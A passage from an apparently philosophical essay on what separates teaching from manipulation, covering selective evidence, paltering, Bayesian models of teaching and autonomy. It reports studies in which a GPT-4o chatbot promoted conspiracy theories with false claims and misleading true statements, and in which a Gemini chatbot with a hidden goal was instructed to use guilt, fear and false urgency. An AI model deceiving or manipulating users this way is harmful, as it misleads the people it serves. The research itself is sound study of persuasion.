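| Safeguards removed, allowed to lie | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, allowed to lie | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

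When the chatbot was free to lie, it was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them, and the small differences between the two effects were not statistically reliable. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the standard model still tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations. Refutation did produce more large shifts in belief. Among people who talked to the version without safeguards, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The promoting chatbot seems to have convinced many people that there might be something in the theory, while the refuting one got a smaller group to drop it more or less completely.

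Participants could not judge whether a belief was true by the quality of the experience. With both versions that could lie, they rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger than the refuting one's, said it told them more that was new to them, and found it less adversarial. They rated the two as about equally biased.

Costello and colleagues then told the people who had heard the case for a theory that the AI may have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. The correction worked, but under ideal conditions that people who pick up a false belief elsewhere rarely get. It came straight away, from a chatbot that had access to the whole earlier conversation.

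In the third experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was promoting or refuting a conspiracy theory. Its persuasiveness barely changed when it was refuting the theory, but fell by roughly two-thirds when it was promoting it. Part of the fall came from the roughly 15 per cent of cases in which it failed to argue for the theory. A review of 60 such conversations found that it often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than when it argued against it. Requiring accurate statements therefore helps a good deal, presumably because false theories usually have less true evidence in their favour.

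But belief in the conspiracy theories still rose, by 4.6 points on average. The few remaining false claims might explain some of that, though probably not all of it. In the third experiment, the promoting chatbot raised belief by 8.2 points across the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. These conversations are not a fair sample, because participants chose their own topics and accurate arguments may be easiest to find for the least far-fetched theories. Costello and colleagues think the chatbot was *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. It could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put true claims side by side to hint at a false conclusion. *JANUS* (2026), a study of how language models distort a message while sticking to the facts, lists further methods from older research on people, such as changing the order of arguments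 or the precision of numbers.

Showing the learner only the three successes from File B is paltering in its simplest form. All three records are genuine and would pass a fact-check, yet the learner ends up confident of a claim that the full file is strong evidence against. So the criterion has to apply to the resulting belief, not just the statements that produce it. This makes it much harder to enforce, because a statement can be checked against a source, but checking the belief also requires the seven records that the seller withheld.

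A fourth experiment, which brought the paper's total to 3,996 participants, tested GPT-5.2, a later model. That model almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, so the results for GPT-4o do not hold for every chatbot.

### True beliefs by bad means

An influence can produce a true belief without being good teaching. When Costello and colleagues' chatbot had no safeguards, 11.8 per cent of its claims against conspiracy theories were false, but the people it talked to still finished with more accurate beliefs about their theories, on average. Few of us would excuse invented evidence for that reason. The false claims were also unnecessary, since the chatbot that had to be accurate refuted the theories about as well.

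The farmer's sister, with her four hand-picked plots, is a harder case because she says nothing false. The belief she wants her brother to hold is true, the large trials support it, and he ends up with a more accurate view of the fertiliser, so on a natural reading she meets all three versions of the criterion.

One could fail her under the accuracy version because her brother now believes that the four plots fairly represent the ten, but the verdict would then depend on a side effect she could avoid. Suppose instead that she repeats the fertiliser's name approvingly at every meal until he believes in it. He has no false beliefs about any plots, but he still has no reason for his true belief. Hand would rule out both methods, because he allows teachers to persuade only by rational means: appealing to an authority that pupils recognise, or presenting all the relevant evidence with sound arguments.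 This seems to me the right verdict, but it follows from a rule about method and does not depend on the requirement of truth.

### Teaching what is not quite true

Physics courses usually begin with objects that slide without friction. A pupil who took this literally would expect a book pushed across a table to keep going, which is a worse prediction than he would have made before the lesson. Yet he needs the frictionless case to understand why the book stops. Models of this kind are common in research as well as in schools. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) argues that they let people understand things they could not understand from the truth alone. *How to Justify Teaching False Science* is more cautious, arguing that the conflict with teaching only what is true can be resolved only in part, by making the aim of science lessons an understanding of how science works instead of a stock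 of facts.

Many simplifications do not break a rule against teaching falsehoods. A teacher who says "ignoring friction" makes a true statement about what would happen without it. Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, calls a falsehood *transparent* if the speaker makes it plain that it is not true. Non-transparent falsehoods are harder cases, as when a teacher describes electrons circling the nucleus like planets and lets the class think that atoms are really like that.

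Lepoutre defends some non-transparent falsehoods, even when experts could easily have said something more accurate. Such falsehoods can help by removing distracting detail, exaggerating a feature that people would otherwise miss, or making a strange subject familiar. For instance, the ozone "hole" was an especially thin area of the ozone layer. Someone new to the problem who came to believe in a hole was wrong about the detail but better informed about the danger. The lesson therefore meets the accuracy version of the criterion, though not the truth version.

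A salesman could offer the same excuse for exaggerating, so it matters which beliefs the falsehood improves. Lepoutre has qualms about one of his own examples, in which the American health official Anthony Fauci, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, played down how well masks worked, partly to prevent a shortage for health workers. Even if his motive was good, the statement made people's beliefs about masks less accurate and didn't otherwise improve their understanding of masks.

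Simplification can also leave more learners with the full truth in the end. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 207 people learned to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. Six of the eight bugs followed a rule about a single feature, such as the wings, and two were exceptions. One group saw only rule-following bugs at first and gradually more exceptions later. Another saw a steady mixture, and another saw most of the exceptions early. Every group saw each bug equally often overall, with the correct label.

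In the second of five blocks, 87.5 per cent of the people who started with the rule were applying it even to its exceptions. By the final test, 65.3 per cent of them had learned both the rule and its exceptions, compared with 44.4 per cent of those who saw a steady mixture and 19.4 per cent of those who saw the exceptions early. A second experiment with 1,027 people again favoured starting with the rule. These results are a good reason to judge a course by what people have learned by the end. However, 22.2 per cent of the rule-first group were still using the rule without its exceptions at the test, though this share was higher in the steady-mixture group, at 30.2 per cent.

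### Examples that are clearer than life

*Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (Patil, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) uses machine teaching to work out when an unrepresentative lesson makes a learner most accurate. The learner sorts lines into two categories by length. Longer lines usually belong to one category and shorter lines to the other, but the labels are partly random, so even a perfect learner would be wrong 21.6 per cent of the time. The teacher picks 20 training examples to minimise the learner's expected error on 60 test lines that follow the real pattern.

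In their model, the learner compares a new line with the examples in memory. Each example counts for less the further its length is from the new line's. Adding these similarities up for each category gives two totals, S₁ and S₂, and the learner picks category 1 with probability

P(category 1) = (b + S₁)^γ / ((b + S₁)^γ + (b + S₂)^γ)

The term b stands for irrelevant memories that the line brings to mind, and γ for how much the learner can retrieve before deciding. If b + S₁ is 1.5 times b + S₂, a learner with γ = 1 chooses category 1 only 60 per cent of the time. This rises to about 87 per cent with γ = 4.8, the value that Patil and colleagues estimated from earlier data on people, and the choice is almost certain with γ at ten times that value. A learner with a limited memory therefore makes mistakes when the totals are close, and the teacher can help by keeping the totals far apart.

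The best lesson for this learner puts the examples in two tight clumps far from the boundary, one on each side, and gives every line the more likely label for its length. The table compares the model's expected errors after this lesson and three others.

| Training examples | Error with limited memory | Error with ample memory |
|---|---|---|
| Two clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread evenly outwards | 26.1% | 21.6% |
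| Two clumps near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random sample with real labels | 33.2% (average) | 26.2% (average) |

Patil and colleagues tried all four lessons on 600 people recruited online, who sorted 20 lines with feedback and then 60 without. People trained on the far clumps or the evenly spread lines did better on the test than those trained on a random sample, and those trained on the near clumps did worst, as the limited-memory model predicts. Of all participants, 97 per cent could tell which of the two near-boundary lines was longer, so poor eyesight does not explain the result.

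In this test, people learned less from a random sample, which seems the most honest lesson available, than from a selection that left out every awkward case. But the test measured only how people sorted the lines, not how reliable they thought the categories were. Someone who has had perfectly consistent feedback can't know that even the best possible learner is wrong a fifth of the time. A trainee doctor who learned from unusually clear scans might classify new ones better and still be too sure of her diagnoses, which is what worried Tillson.

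### Teachers who are wrong and questions that are open

A teacher can be sincere and careful but mistaken. Fisher and Tallant deny that teaching must involve knowledge, and it would be odd to say that she had manipulated her class. She still fails the truth version. So does the county adviser if the fertiliser is useless and his random draw just happened to pick four successful cases.

Tillson judges teachers by what they intend and what they risk, because judging them by actual results would make the verdict on their conduct depend on freak outcomes. The adviser's way of choosing was unlikely to produce four winners from those ten plots, while the salesman's was certain to. Good intentions are not a complete defence, though. A teacher who could easily have checked a claim and did not is negligent, and Tillson thinks a teacher also does wrong by acting in ways that promote a view on an open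 question, even without meaning to. This includes small acts such as nodding at one pupil's answer and raising an eyebrow at another's.

Teachers can also be wrong about whether a question is open. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020), a reply to Hand about classroom discussions of ethics, accepts that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrinating anyone, but warns that they will often mistake a controversial moral standard for an uncontroversial one. Hand (2020) rejects the objections that all moral standards are controversial and that teachers can't reasonably be expected to sort the justified ones from the controversial ones. He still defends the epistemic criterion in *Revisited* (2026), which surveys the objections made since 2008.

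Tillson would have teachers follow the consensus of experts, so that they seldom have to judge for themselves which beliefs are true. Maughn Gregory, another critic of Hand, would rather have them teach pupils how to form and test beliefs than which beliefs to hold. Tillson replies that few teachers, let alone pupils, know enough to weigh the evidence on every subject. If a class discussion casts doubt on special relativity, the class has probably not understood it. Deferring to experts can, however, delay the teaching of a true theory. Experts were at first divided over Darwin's theory, and Tillson would have had teachers wait until they accepted it, even though he allows that Darwin may already have known it was true.

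He trusts a consensus because agreement adds to the evidence, as when several people work out a difficult sum and get the same answer. That depends on the agreement being real. Lepoutre describes scientific panels whose dissenting members keep quiet so that the panel can state a single position, for example on how far the sea will rise. He thinks their silence can help the public see, correctly, that the position has strong support. But a teacher who relies on the panel's statement will see more agreement than there was, so she would do better to ask for the range of the members' estimates as well.

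## Does the influence work through the learner's reasoning?

The farmer's sister gave her brother a well-supported belief, but she still seems to have tricked him. A common explanation is that she did not let him think it through for himself. On this view, a teacher offers reasons and lets the learner weigh them, while a manipulator bypasses or subverts the learner's capacity to do so.

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler stated the favourable half of this view in *The Language of Education* (1960). He held that a teacher must, at some points at least, submit to the pupil's independent judgement and demand for reasons. The words "at some points" allow a teacher to drill multiplication tables, as long as the teacher will explain why seven eights make fifty-six when a pupil asks. They also mean that a single lesson may not be enough to tell a teacher from a manipulator. The farmer would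 notice no difference between the adviser and the salesman unless he asked why he was looking at these four plots. The adviser could then tell him, while the salesman would have to lie or change the subject.

### Bypassing, trickery and too little reflection

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) rejects the view that manipulators always bypass or subvert reason, which he says is dominant in philosophy. He defines rational capacities as the abilities to revise beliefs logically, judge options by one's own values, adjust to new information and act on the result. If bypassing these capacities means that they play no part at all, the clearest cases are imaginary, such as a villain who controls a man's choices by acting directly on his brain. Real manipulators usually need their targets to reason. In one of Gorin's cases, a politician with no religious faith quotes Scripture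 so that religious voters will infer that he is one of them. The plan would fail if they could not draw that inference.

On a looser version of this criterion, influence only has to be hidden to count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, on which the target is not aware of how the influence works and could not easily become aware of it. The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative but obvious to the target. This objection has less force for beliefs, since a teenager can nag a parent into buying a phone without convincing the parent that anyone needs one. But the definition could also count ordinary teaching as manipulation, because pupils rarely know why a geologist chose to show them one piece of granite over another, and most of them could not easily find out.

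Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In his 1996 account, a manipulator tries to put someone into a faulty mental state, one that falls short of the norms for its kind. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice at hand. Shakespeare's Iago produces all three faults in Othello. The sister who praises the fertiliser at every meal produces only the fault of attention in her brother, since his resulting belief is true.

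Defenders of this account disagree about how to judge whether a mental state is faulty. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own standards, while in Jason Hanna's version the state must actually be faulty. Noggle's version gives the better verdict on a careful teacher who sincerely passes on a mistake, because Hanna's makes her a manipulator. However, Noggle's version also implies that a preacher who terrifies children with hell isn't manipulating them if he considers terror the appropriate response.

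In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative when it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. This realistically allows for degrees, but the verdict then depends on how much reflection is enough. The test also has trouble with the two clearest cases. A child taught the seven times table by chanting hardly reflects at all, while the farmer manipulated by the salesman may walk round the four plots for an hour, measure the stalks and do the sums correctly. Anyone who calls the farmer's reflection insufficient has to point to something he didn't know, which can't be found by measuring how hard he thought.

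### Manipulating people with good arguments

Gorin tests several definitions of subversion, each meant to repair the one before. One requires a manipulator to actively disturb the target's thinking, as officials do when they frighten the public before introducing a bill that extends their power. Gorin's counterexample is a doctor who wants a ninety-year-old patient to stop demanding an expensive treatment. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she decides that it is too risky. The doctor manipulates her by using a weakness already present in her thinking, without disturbing it.

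Gorin argues that people can be manipulated even when their reasoning helps them achieve their own ends. In Gorin's example, Jacques is convinced that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over and, reasoning faultlessly from what he already believed and valued, accepts them and kills himself.

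One could answer that reasoning well includes getting one's values right, and that James exploited a bad premise that Jacques already held. Gorin's last two cases involve no bad premise. In *Trust Me*, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and prepares for it by giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and true, easily checked statements. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In *Global Warming*, a candidate who cares only about cutting emissions campaigns persuasively for whatever other policies are popular, wins, and then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones. In both cases, people acted on good reasons and were still manipulated.

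These cases are a bigger problem for a theory of manipulated actions than for a theory of manipulated beliefs. An honest philosopher could have given Jacques the same arguments and left him with the same belief about God, and James's greed is no reason to think the arguments are worse. James used a properly formed belief to kill someone. *Trust Me* is closer to teaching, because the speaker wants the listener to believe that the speaker is reliable, and stages the conduct that serves as evidence. The listener mistakes those two months for a fair sample of how the speaker behaves, and the salesman's farmer makes the same mistake about the four plots.

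Gorin's own proposal appears in a working draft. In it, Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation *fails to track reasons*. Someone who is trying to persuade you rationally and suddenly realises that her argument is unsound will normally stop, even if you have not noticed and are nodding along, because she wants you to be convinced for the right reasons. A manipulator has no such motive to stop while the argument is working. Gorin distinguishes three ways to fail:

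- The manipulator does not believe that the target has good reason to do what he wants.
- Good reasons exist, but they are not what moves the manipulator, as in *Trust Me*.
- The manipulator is moved by the target's good reasons but chooses the means only because they work. Gorin calls this *paternalistic* manipulation, and the farmer's sister is an example.

Part of this proposal can be checked against a teaching policy. With the ten patient records, the honest teacher's choice depends on what the file supports, while the seller's does not. But Gorin also requires the right motive, which makes his test stricter. A tutor might explain algebra soundly and drop any explanation that turns out to be wrong, but only because parents pay him for exam passes. His motives do not track his pupils' reasons for believing the algebra, so on Gorin's account he is manipulating them, which is hard to accept.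 Looking only at the policy gives a better verdict on the tutor, but it would not identify the liar in *Trust Me* as a manipulator unless the record were long enough to include the lie.

### Nudges that carry information

Gorin shows that an influence can consist entirely of good arguments and still be manipulative. Conversely, the philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019) that many nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, give people reasons even though they contain no argument. A default option or a choice of words can work as an implicit recommendation, which it is often sensible to take into account.

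A patient could rationally respond differently to "ninety per cent survive" and "ten per cent die", even though they report the same statistic, because the doctor's choice between them can be evidence of his opinion. Suppose that doctors who favour an operation talk about survival 80 per cent of the time, and doctors who have doubts about it do so 40 per cent of the time. If a patient initially thinks her doctor is equally likely to favour or doubt the operation, hearing him talk about survival should raise her probability that he favours it from one half to two thirds.

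Levy's argument makes it much harder to prove that an influence bypasses reason, but it does not clear Gorin's doctor. The patient correctly infers that he opposes the treatment, but she thinks he is warning her about a danger to herself. He actually opposes it because he thinks she will not live long enough to benefit and that someone else should have the resources. His wording is good evidence only if he chose it for the reason she supposes. This is another mistaken assumption about sampling, this time about how descriptions were chosen rather than plots.

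Not every nudge carries a recommendation. A customer who takes the fruit at eye level may have seen its position as advice or just grabbed the nearest thing. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling people that a coin toss had determined the wording or layout. If people were responding to a recommendation, the effect should disappear. Any remaining effect would support the older view that such nudges bypass reasoning.

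In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) describes a film about factory farming that has almost no narration but can give viewers excellent reasons to change their minds without stating any of them. He also describes a historian who sets out facts in a sober and apparently neutral style but may have picked only those that flatter his hero. McKenna uses Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas's definition of rational persuasion, in which the persuader changes someone's attitude only by giving reasons, the other person adopts the attitude because of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. The fertiliser salesman meets every condition, since four plots on which the fertiliser did better are a reason to think that it works, and they are why the farmer thinks so. McKenna says that someone like the historian may be engaging in rational persuasion and is clearly being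 manipulative.

### A learner with nothing to bypass

The criterion has a problem in the formal models because every lesson meets it, including the three successes from File B. An ideal Bayesian learner changes his mind only by multiplying priors by likelihoods. He has no moods for a teacher to exploit, and a choice of words affects him only to the extent that it is evidence, so every lesson works through his reasoning.

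The criterion can distinguish teaching from manipulation only if it specifies what a manipulator exploits instead of the learner's reasoning. The obvious candidate is a known error in the learning rule or the sampling assumption. We can test whether a lesson depends on such an error by comparing its effect on the learner with its effect on an imaginary learner who doesn't make the error.

| Lesson | Learner's error | Belief with the error | Belief without it | Truth, or what the full record supports |
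|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid at 29°, liquid at 91° | Guesses the midpoint | Melts at 60° | Melts somewhere between 29° and 91° | 30° |
| Salesman's four plots | Thinks he picked at random | 87% | 55% | 30% |
| Adviser's four plots | None | 87% | 87% | 30% |
| False example (x = 1, y = 2) | Shrinks estimates by half | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The comparison distinguishes the salesman from the adviser, which the truth of the belief and the amount of reflection could not do. It also gives a reason to be uneasy about the sister. Her brother would be right to trust the fertiliser on other grounds, but if he had known how she picked her four plots, they would have raised his confidence only from 50 to 55 per cent.

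It is harsh to say the farmer made an "error", though, because he had no reason to suspect the salesman and he did the arithmetic properly. Someone who assumes that a guide is showing him a fair sample may be trusting without being careless, so a manipulator can exploit a sensible learner. Accounts that look for damage to the learner's reasoning therefore tend to miss manipulation like the salesman's.

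Good teachers sometimes rely on a learner's errors too, as the last row of the table shows. In Zhu's marble example, if the learner had begun by believing the right proportions just as firmly, the extra blue marbles would have left him expecting 70 per cent blue instead of the true 60. Music teachers do something similar when they correct a pupil's habit of rushing by telling him to play more slowly than the marked tempo. A pupil who kept good time would follow the instruction and play too slowly.

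Other lessons allow for a weakness without depending on it. Patil and colleagues' two clumps of clear examples helped learners with limited memories, and in the model they served a learner with ample memory as well as the alternatives did. Such a lesson would still work if the learner improved, unlike the false example or the salesman's tour.

Condemning every lesson that needs the learner's error would be too strict. But excusing those that use an error to bring the learner closer to what the full evidence supports would clear the sister as well as Zhu's teacher and the music teacher, and the verdict would again depend on whether the target was well supported. The music teacher seems to differ from the sister in that the pupil knows he rushes and can see what the instruction is for.

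### Misleading clues in the rectangle game

If manipulators exploit people's assumptions about how evidence is selected, it matters how well people can correct those assumptions. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023) tested this in *Inferring the truth from deception* with a guessing game. Participants tried to identify a rectangle hidden on a 10-by-10 grid. They received four clues, each marking a square as inside or outside the rectangle, and drew their best guess after each one. The clue provider knew the correct rectangle and could choose misleading clues, but could not lie.

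The game is based on the Bayesian pedagogy formula, whose exponent α sets how strongly a teacher favours helpful lessons. A negative α describes a provider who favours clues that make the truth look less likely.

In the patient records example, suppose that a teacher with α = −1 knows that the treatment has the 70 per cent success rate and can show any three records. She will show three failures about 70 per cent of the time. A learner who knows that she is trying to mislead him, and that she thinks he trusts her, should treat what she shows as evidence for the opposite conclusion. If she shows three successes, he should lower his probability for the higher success rate from 0.5 to 0.073. A learner who took the same records for a random draw would raise it to 0.927.

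In the rectangle game, a helpful provider marks squares near the corners, so the learner should draw the smallest rectangle that fits the clues. If the provider is unhelpful, the learner should generally draw a large one. Alister and colleagues told half of the participants about their provider, a student called Ellie. In the helpful version, she earned more the closer participants came to the true rectangle. In the random version, she only labelled squares that a computer had picked. In the other two versions, she earned more the further participants were from the true rectangle. The "misleading" Ellie believed that participants did not know about this incentive, while the "uninformative" Ellie knew that they did. The other half of the participants heard nothing about Ellie and had only the clues.

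Each person played eight rounds. The clues in the second and eighth rounds were the same for everyone, to allow a direct comparison, and the other six rounds used clues typical of the provider. The first experiment had 798 participants. The second had 804, who also saw the true rectangle after every odd-numbered round. At the end, everyone said which of the four kinds of provider they thought they had. The table gives the percentage who were right.

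| Experiment | Told about the provider? | Helpful | Random | Misleading | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 82% | 64% | 83% | 89% |
| First | No | 46% | 30% | 5% | 47% |
| Second | Yes | 94% | 51% | 81% | 82% |
| Second | No | 76% | 30% | 3% | 47% |

Alister and colleagues conclude that people could tell when clues were unhelpful, but this holds mainly for participants who had been told so at the start. The scoring was also generous, because participants with either a misleading or an uninformative provider got credit for answering "misleading" or "uninformative". Random guessing would have been right half the time, so the 47 per cent for the uninformative provider is no better than chance. Among participants who had only the misleading provider's clues to go on, 95 to 97 per cent thought she was helpful or random, and seeing the true rectangle after half of the rounds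 did not improve their answers.

People did not adjust their guesses enough for what they knew about the provider. In the first experiment, participants in every group mostly drew tight rectangles, as if the clues came from someone helpful, and so did those who correctly described their provider at the end. In the second experiment, people with unhelpful providers drew somewhat larger rectangles, but on average they behaved as if the clues were random. They had stopped trusting the provider without learning to read her clues as attempts to mislead. Many said they didn't know what to make of the clues and had guessed.

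Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, report a fuller series of these experiments and call the pattern a *helpful bias*. Participants assumed that the provider meant well unless they had explicit feedback, and even then they adjusted less than they should have under the Bayesian model. The earlier paper had suggested that people might recognize unhelpful providers more easily if they had first provided clues themselves. But in the third experiment of the new series, people with that experience found it especially hard to drop the assumption of helpfulness when the clues were random.

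The game may make people look more gullible than they are. The model assumed that participants considered rectangles of every size equally likely before the first clue. If they expected small or medium ones, their guesses would have been smaller than the model predicted for reasons unrelated to trust. The unhelpful Ellie is also an unusual opponent because she wants people to be wrong whatever the truth is, whereas a salesman wants them to believe one particular thing and would be happy for it to be true. Most adults have had practice with salesmen, but very few have had practice with someone who chooses true clues to confuse them.

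### Learners who expect a slanted selection

*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) compares two Bayesian listeners. The credulous listener assumes that speakers are trying to inform him, while the vigilant one allows that they may be trying to persuade him. The paper's example of a persuasive speaker is a researcher paid by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. The credulous listener learned quickly from cooperative speakers, but persuasive ones could easily mislead him. The vigilant listener learned more slowly but came closer to the truth, even when the speaker wanted only to persuade.

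Vigilance works in this model because the listener considers what else the speaker could have said. Barnett and Griffiths (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, use the same kind of listener for cases such as a juror hearing the prosecution, where a weak argument for a claim can count against it. In the example of the three patient records, suppose the learner is sure that the seller could show as many records as he liked and would have shown every success. The learner can then infer from seeing three successes that the file contains only three, so it must be File B. His probability for the higher success rate falls to 0.033, the same as if he had seen the full file with its seven failures.

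The same inference would lead the learner to reject a treatment that probably works if the teacher was honest, held File A and showed only three records to save time. A learner who can't tell whether a teacher is honest must either risk being fooled or learn more slowly from people who mean well. The rectangle experiments suggest that most people risk being fooled, which may be reasonable if most of their teachers are honest.

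### Counting manipulative tactics in conversations with a chatbot

People who build AI systems need a version of the reasoning criterion that they can measure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 3 Pro. The paper defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason, whether by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting information. It distinguishes how often the model attempts this from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour.

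The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investment and health. Participants stated an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the chatbot, which had a hidden goal of moving their view in a particular direction. In one version, it had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, it had the same goal, but its instructions did not mention these tactics and prohibited deceiving anyone or making things up. Afterwards participants stated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

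Akbulut and colleagues measured attempts at manipulation by counting eight tactics, which they call cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A second language model read the chatbot's replies and marked each cue. The researchers had checked this model against 5,401 human annotations, all from conversations about public policy, so they counted cues only in that domain.

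At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of the chatbot's replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was not. On public policy, the two versions did not differ measurably in how often people changed their minds or acted, though both generally had more effect than the cards. The version instructed to manipulate strengthened more people's existing leanings in the investment task and reversed more people's preferences in the health task, but the two versions were about equal on most other measures in those tasks. Without those instructions, the chatbot was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences about health supplements.

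Results also varied by cue. People changed their views less often in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned outsiders or cast doubt on the user's surroundings. These correlations are exploratory, with no correction for the number of comparisons, and Akbulut and colleagues revised them after finding a data-filtering error. They also don't establish causation. A chatbot might appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, in which case fear would correlate with failure even if it helped persuade some people.

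The cues often failed to persuade, but that does not matter to anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong because of how it works, since a clumsy attempt to frighten someone is still an attempt. The results do count against the popular idea that such tactics are an easy way to bypass people's judgement, at least in short conversations with a text chatbot.

However, the list of cues omits selective use of evidence, which is a large gap. Even the comparison group read cards that favoured one side, and a chatbot could present evidence just as one-sided without frightening, shaming or hurrying anyone. If the seller with File B politely showed his three successes and truthfully answered follow-up questions about them, the judge would find no cues.

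## Would the learner endorse how the belief was formed?

The polite seller with File B would rather not tell the learner how he picked his three records. So perhaps we should judge a lesson by whether the learner would endorse the way it worked. That could mean any of four things:

- *Consent beforehand*: the learner agrees to the teacher's method before the lesson.
- *Approval afterwards*: once the learner has the belief, he is content with how he came by it.
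- *Informed approval*: a version of the learner who knew all the relevant facts would be content with it.
- *The disclosure test*: the belief would survive the learner's finding out how the teacher chose the lesson.

These tests give different results for the farmer's sister. Her brother never agreed to look at hand-picked plots and would have refused if she had asked. He might thank her after a good harvest. If he had been fully informed, he would have known about the large trials and might have thanked her straight away. But the belief he formed that day fails the disclosure test, because it depended on his not knowing how she chose the plots.

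### Autonomy and publicity

Philosophers of personal autonomy have long asked when a desire is a person's own. One answer is that it depends on how well her desires fit together now. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, objects that conditioning can produce a perfectly coherent set of desires, and that a manipulator could even shape a whole coherent life, so he considers how the person came to have her desires. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, describes this historical approach as covering how people acquire both beliefs and desires, though in 1991 Christman wrote mainly about preferences and left open whether his model would work for beliefs.

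Christman mentions a proposal by Robert Young that is close to the disclosure test. Young considers a desire autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning how her upbringing produced it. Christman thinks this is nearly right, but that Young's criterion could fail if the conditioning were severe enough to also control what the person identifies with once she knows the truth.

He is wary of judging people by an objective analysis they have not made themselves, because this separates autonomy from the decisions of real people. Informed approval has this problem. The fully informed farmer approves of his sister's trick because he knows that the fertiliser works, so his approval mostly reflects the merits of the fertiliser rather than the trick. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman discusses the opposite problem with actual endorsement, which is that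 most people may lack the self-knowledge it requires. His later book, *The Politics of Persons*, requires less, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. A person can be autonomous without being able to give up her deepest commitments, as long as sustained reflection would not alienate her from them.

The disclosure test also has a source in political philosophy. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adopt what John Rawls called the *publicity principle*, which bars a government from choosing a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens. A teacher can similarly ask whether she would be willing to tell her class how she chose the lesson. It is easier to find out whether she would tell them than how they would feel about it.

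Willingness to defend a method in public may not be enough. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that a nudge can satisfy the principle and still be unacceptable. Much depends on what the government discloses. In *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, Ivanković and Engelen (2019) build on the philosopher Luc Bovens's distinction between announcing a type of technique and announcing each use of it. Bovens thinks a general announcement is too little, since subliminal messages would be no more acceptable if a government admitted to using them. Announcing every use seems too much and might stop some nudges from working. Bovens settles for a standard in between, which requires that a watchful person could detect each use and the intention behind it. The salesman's tour fails this standard because even a watchful person who is shown four plots can't tell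 what happened on the other six.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) go further in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* and define manipulation as hidden influence. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, they wanted a definition that would help identify manipulative practices online. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, points out that on their view the influence must actually stay hidden, so a scheme that the target sees through is only attempted manipulation. He also explains that the view is attractive because persuasion and coercion both happen in the open, so concealment would distinguish manipulation from both.

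Klenk nevertheless rejects the view, because some manipulation is overt. In an example from Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, and she feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. In one from Gorin, a man competing for a promotion with a recovering alcoholic drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and openly wants her to relapse. Klenk concludes that manipulators share carelessness, not secrecy.

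Defenders of the covertness view can reply that a person who sees the pressure can weigh it like any other consideration, so she has either given in to coercion or chosen badly. Others argue that manipulators hide their *intentions*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Radim Belohrad, who claims that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, but the father in Barnhill's example wants exactly what he appears to want.

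But these cases, like nagging, are about getting someone to act. Manipulating a *belief* in the open is harder but still possible. Suppose the seller announces that he has picked out his three best records, and the learner nods and then reacts as if they were a random sample. The seller has hidden nothing, but he still profits from the learner's mistake.

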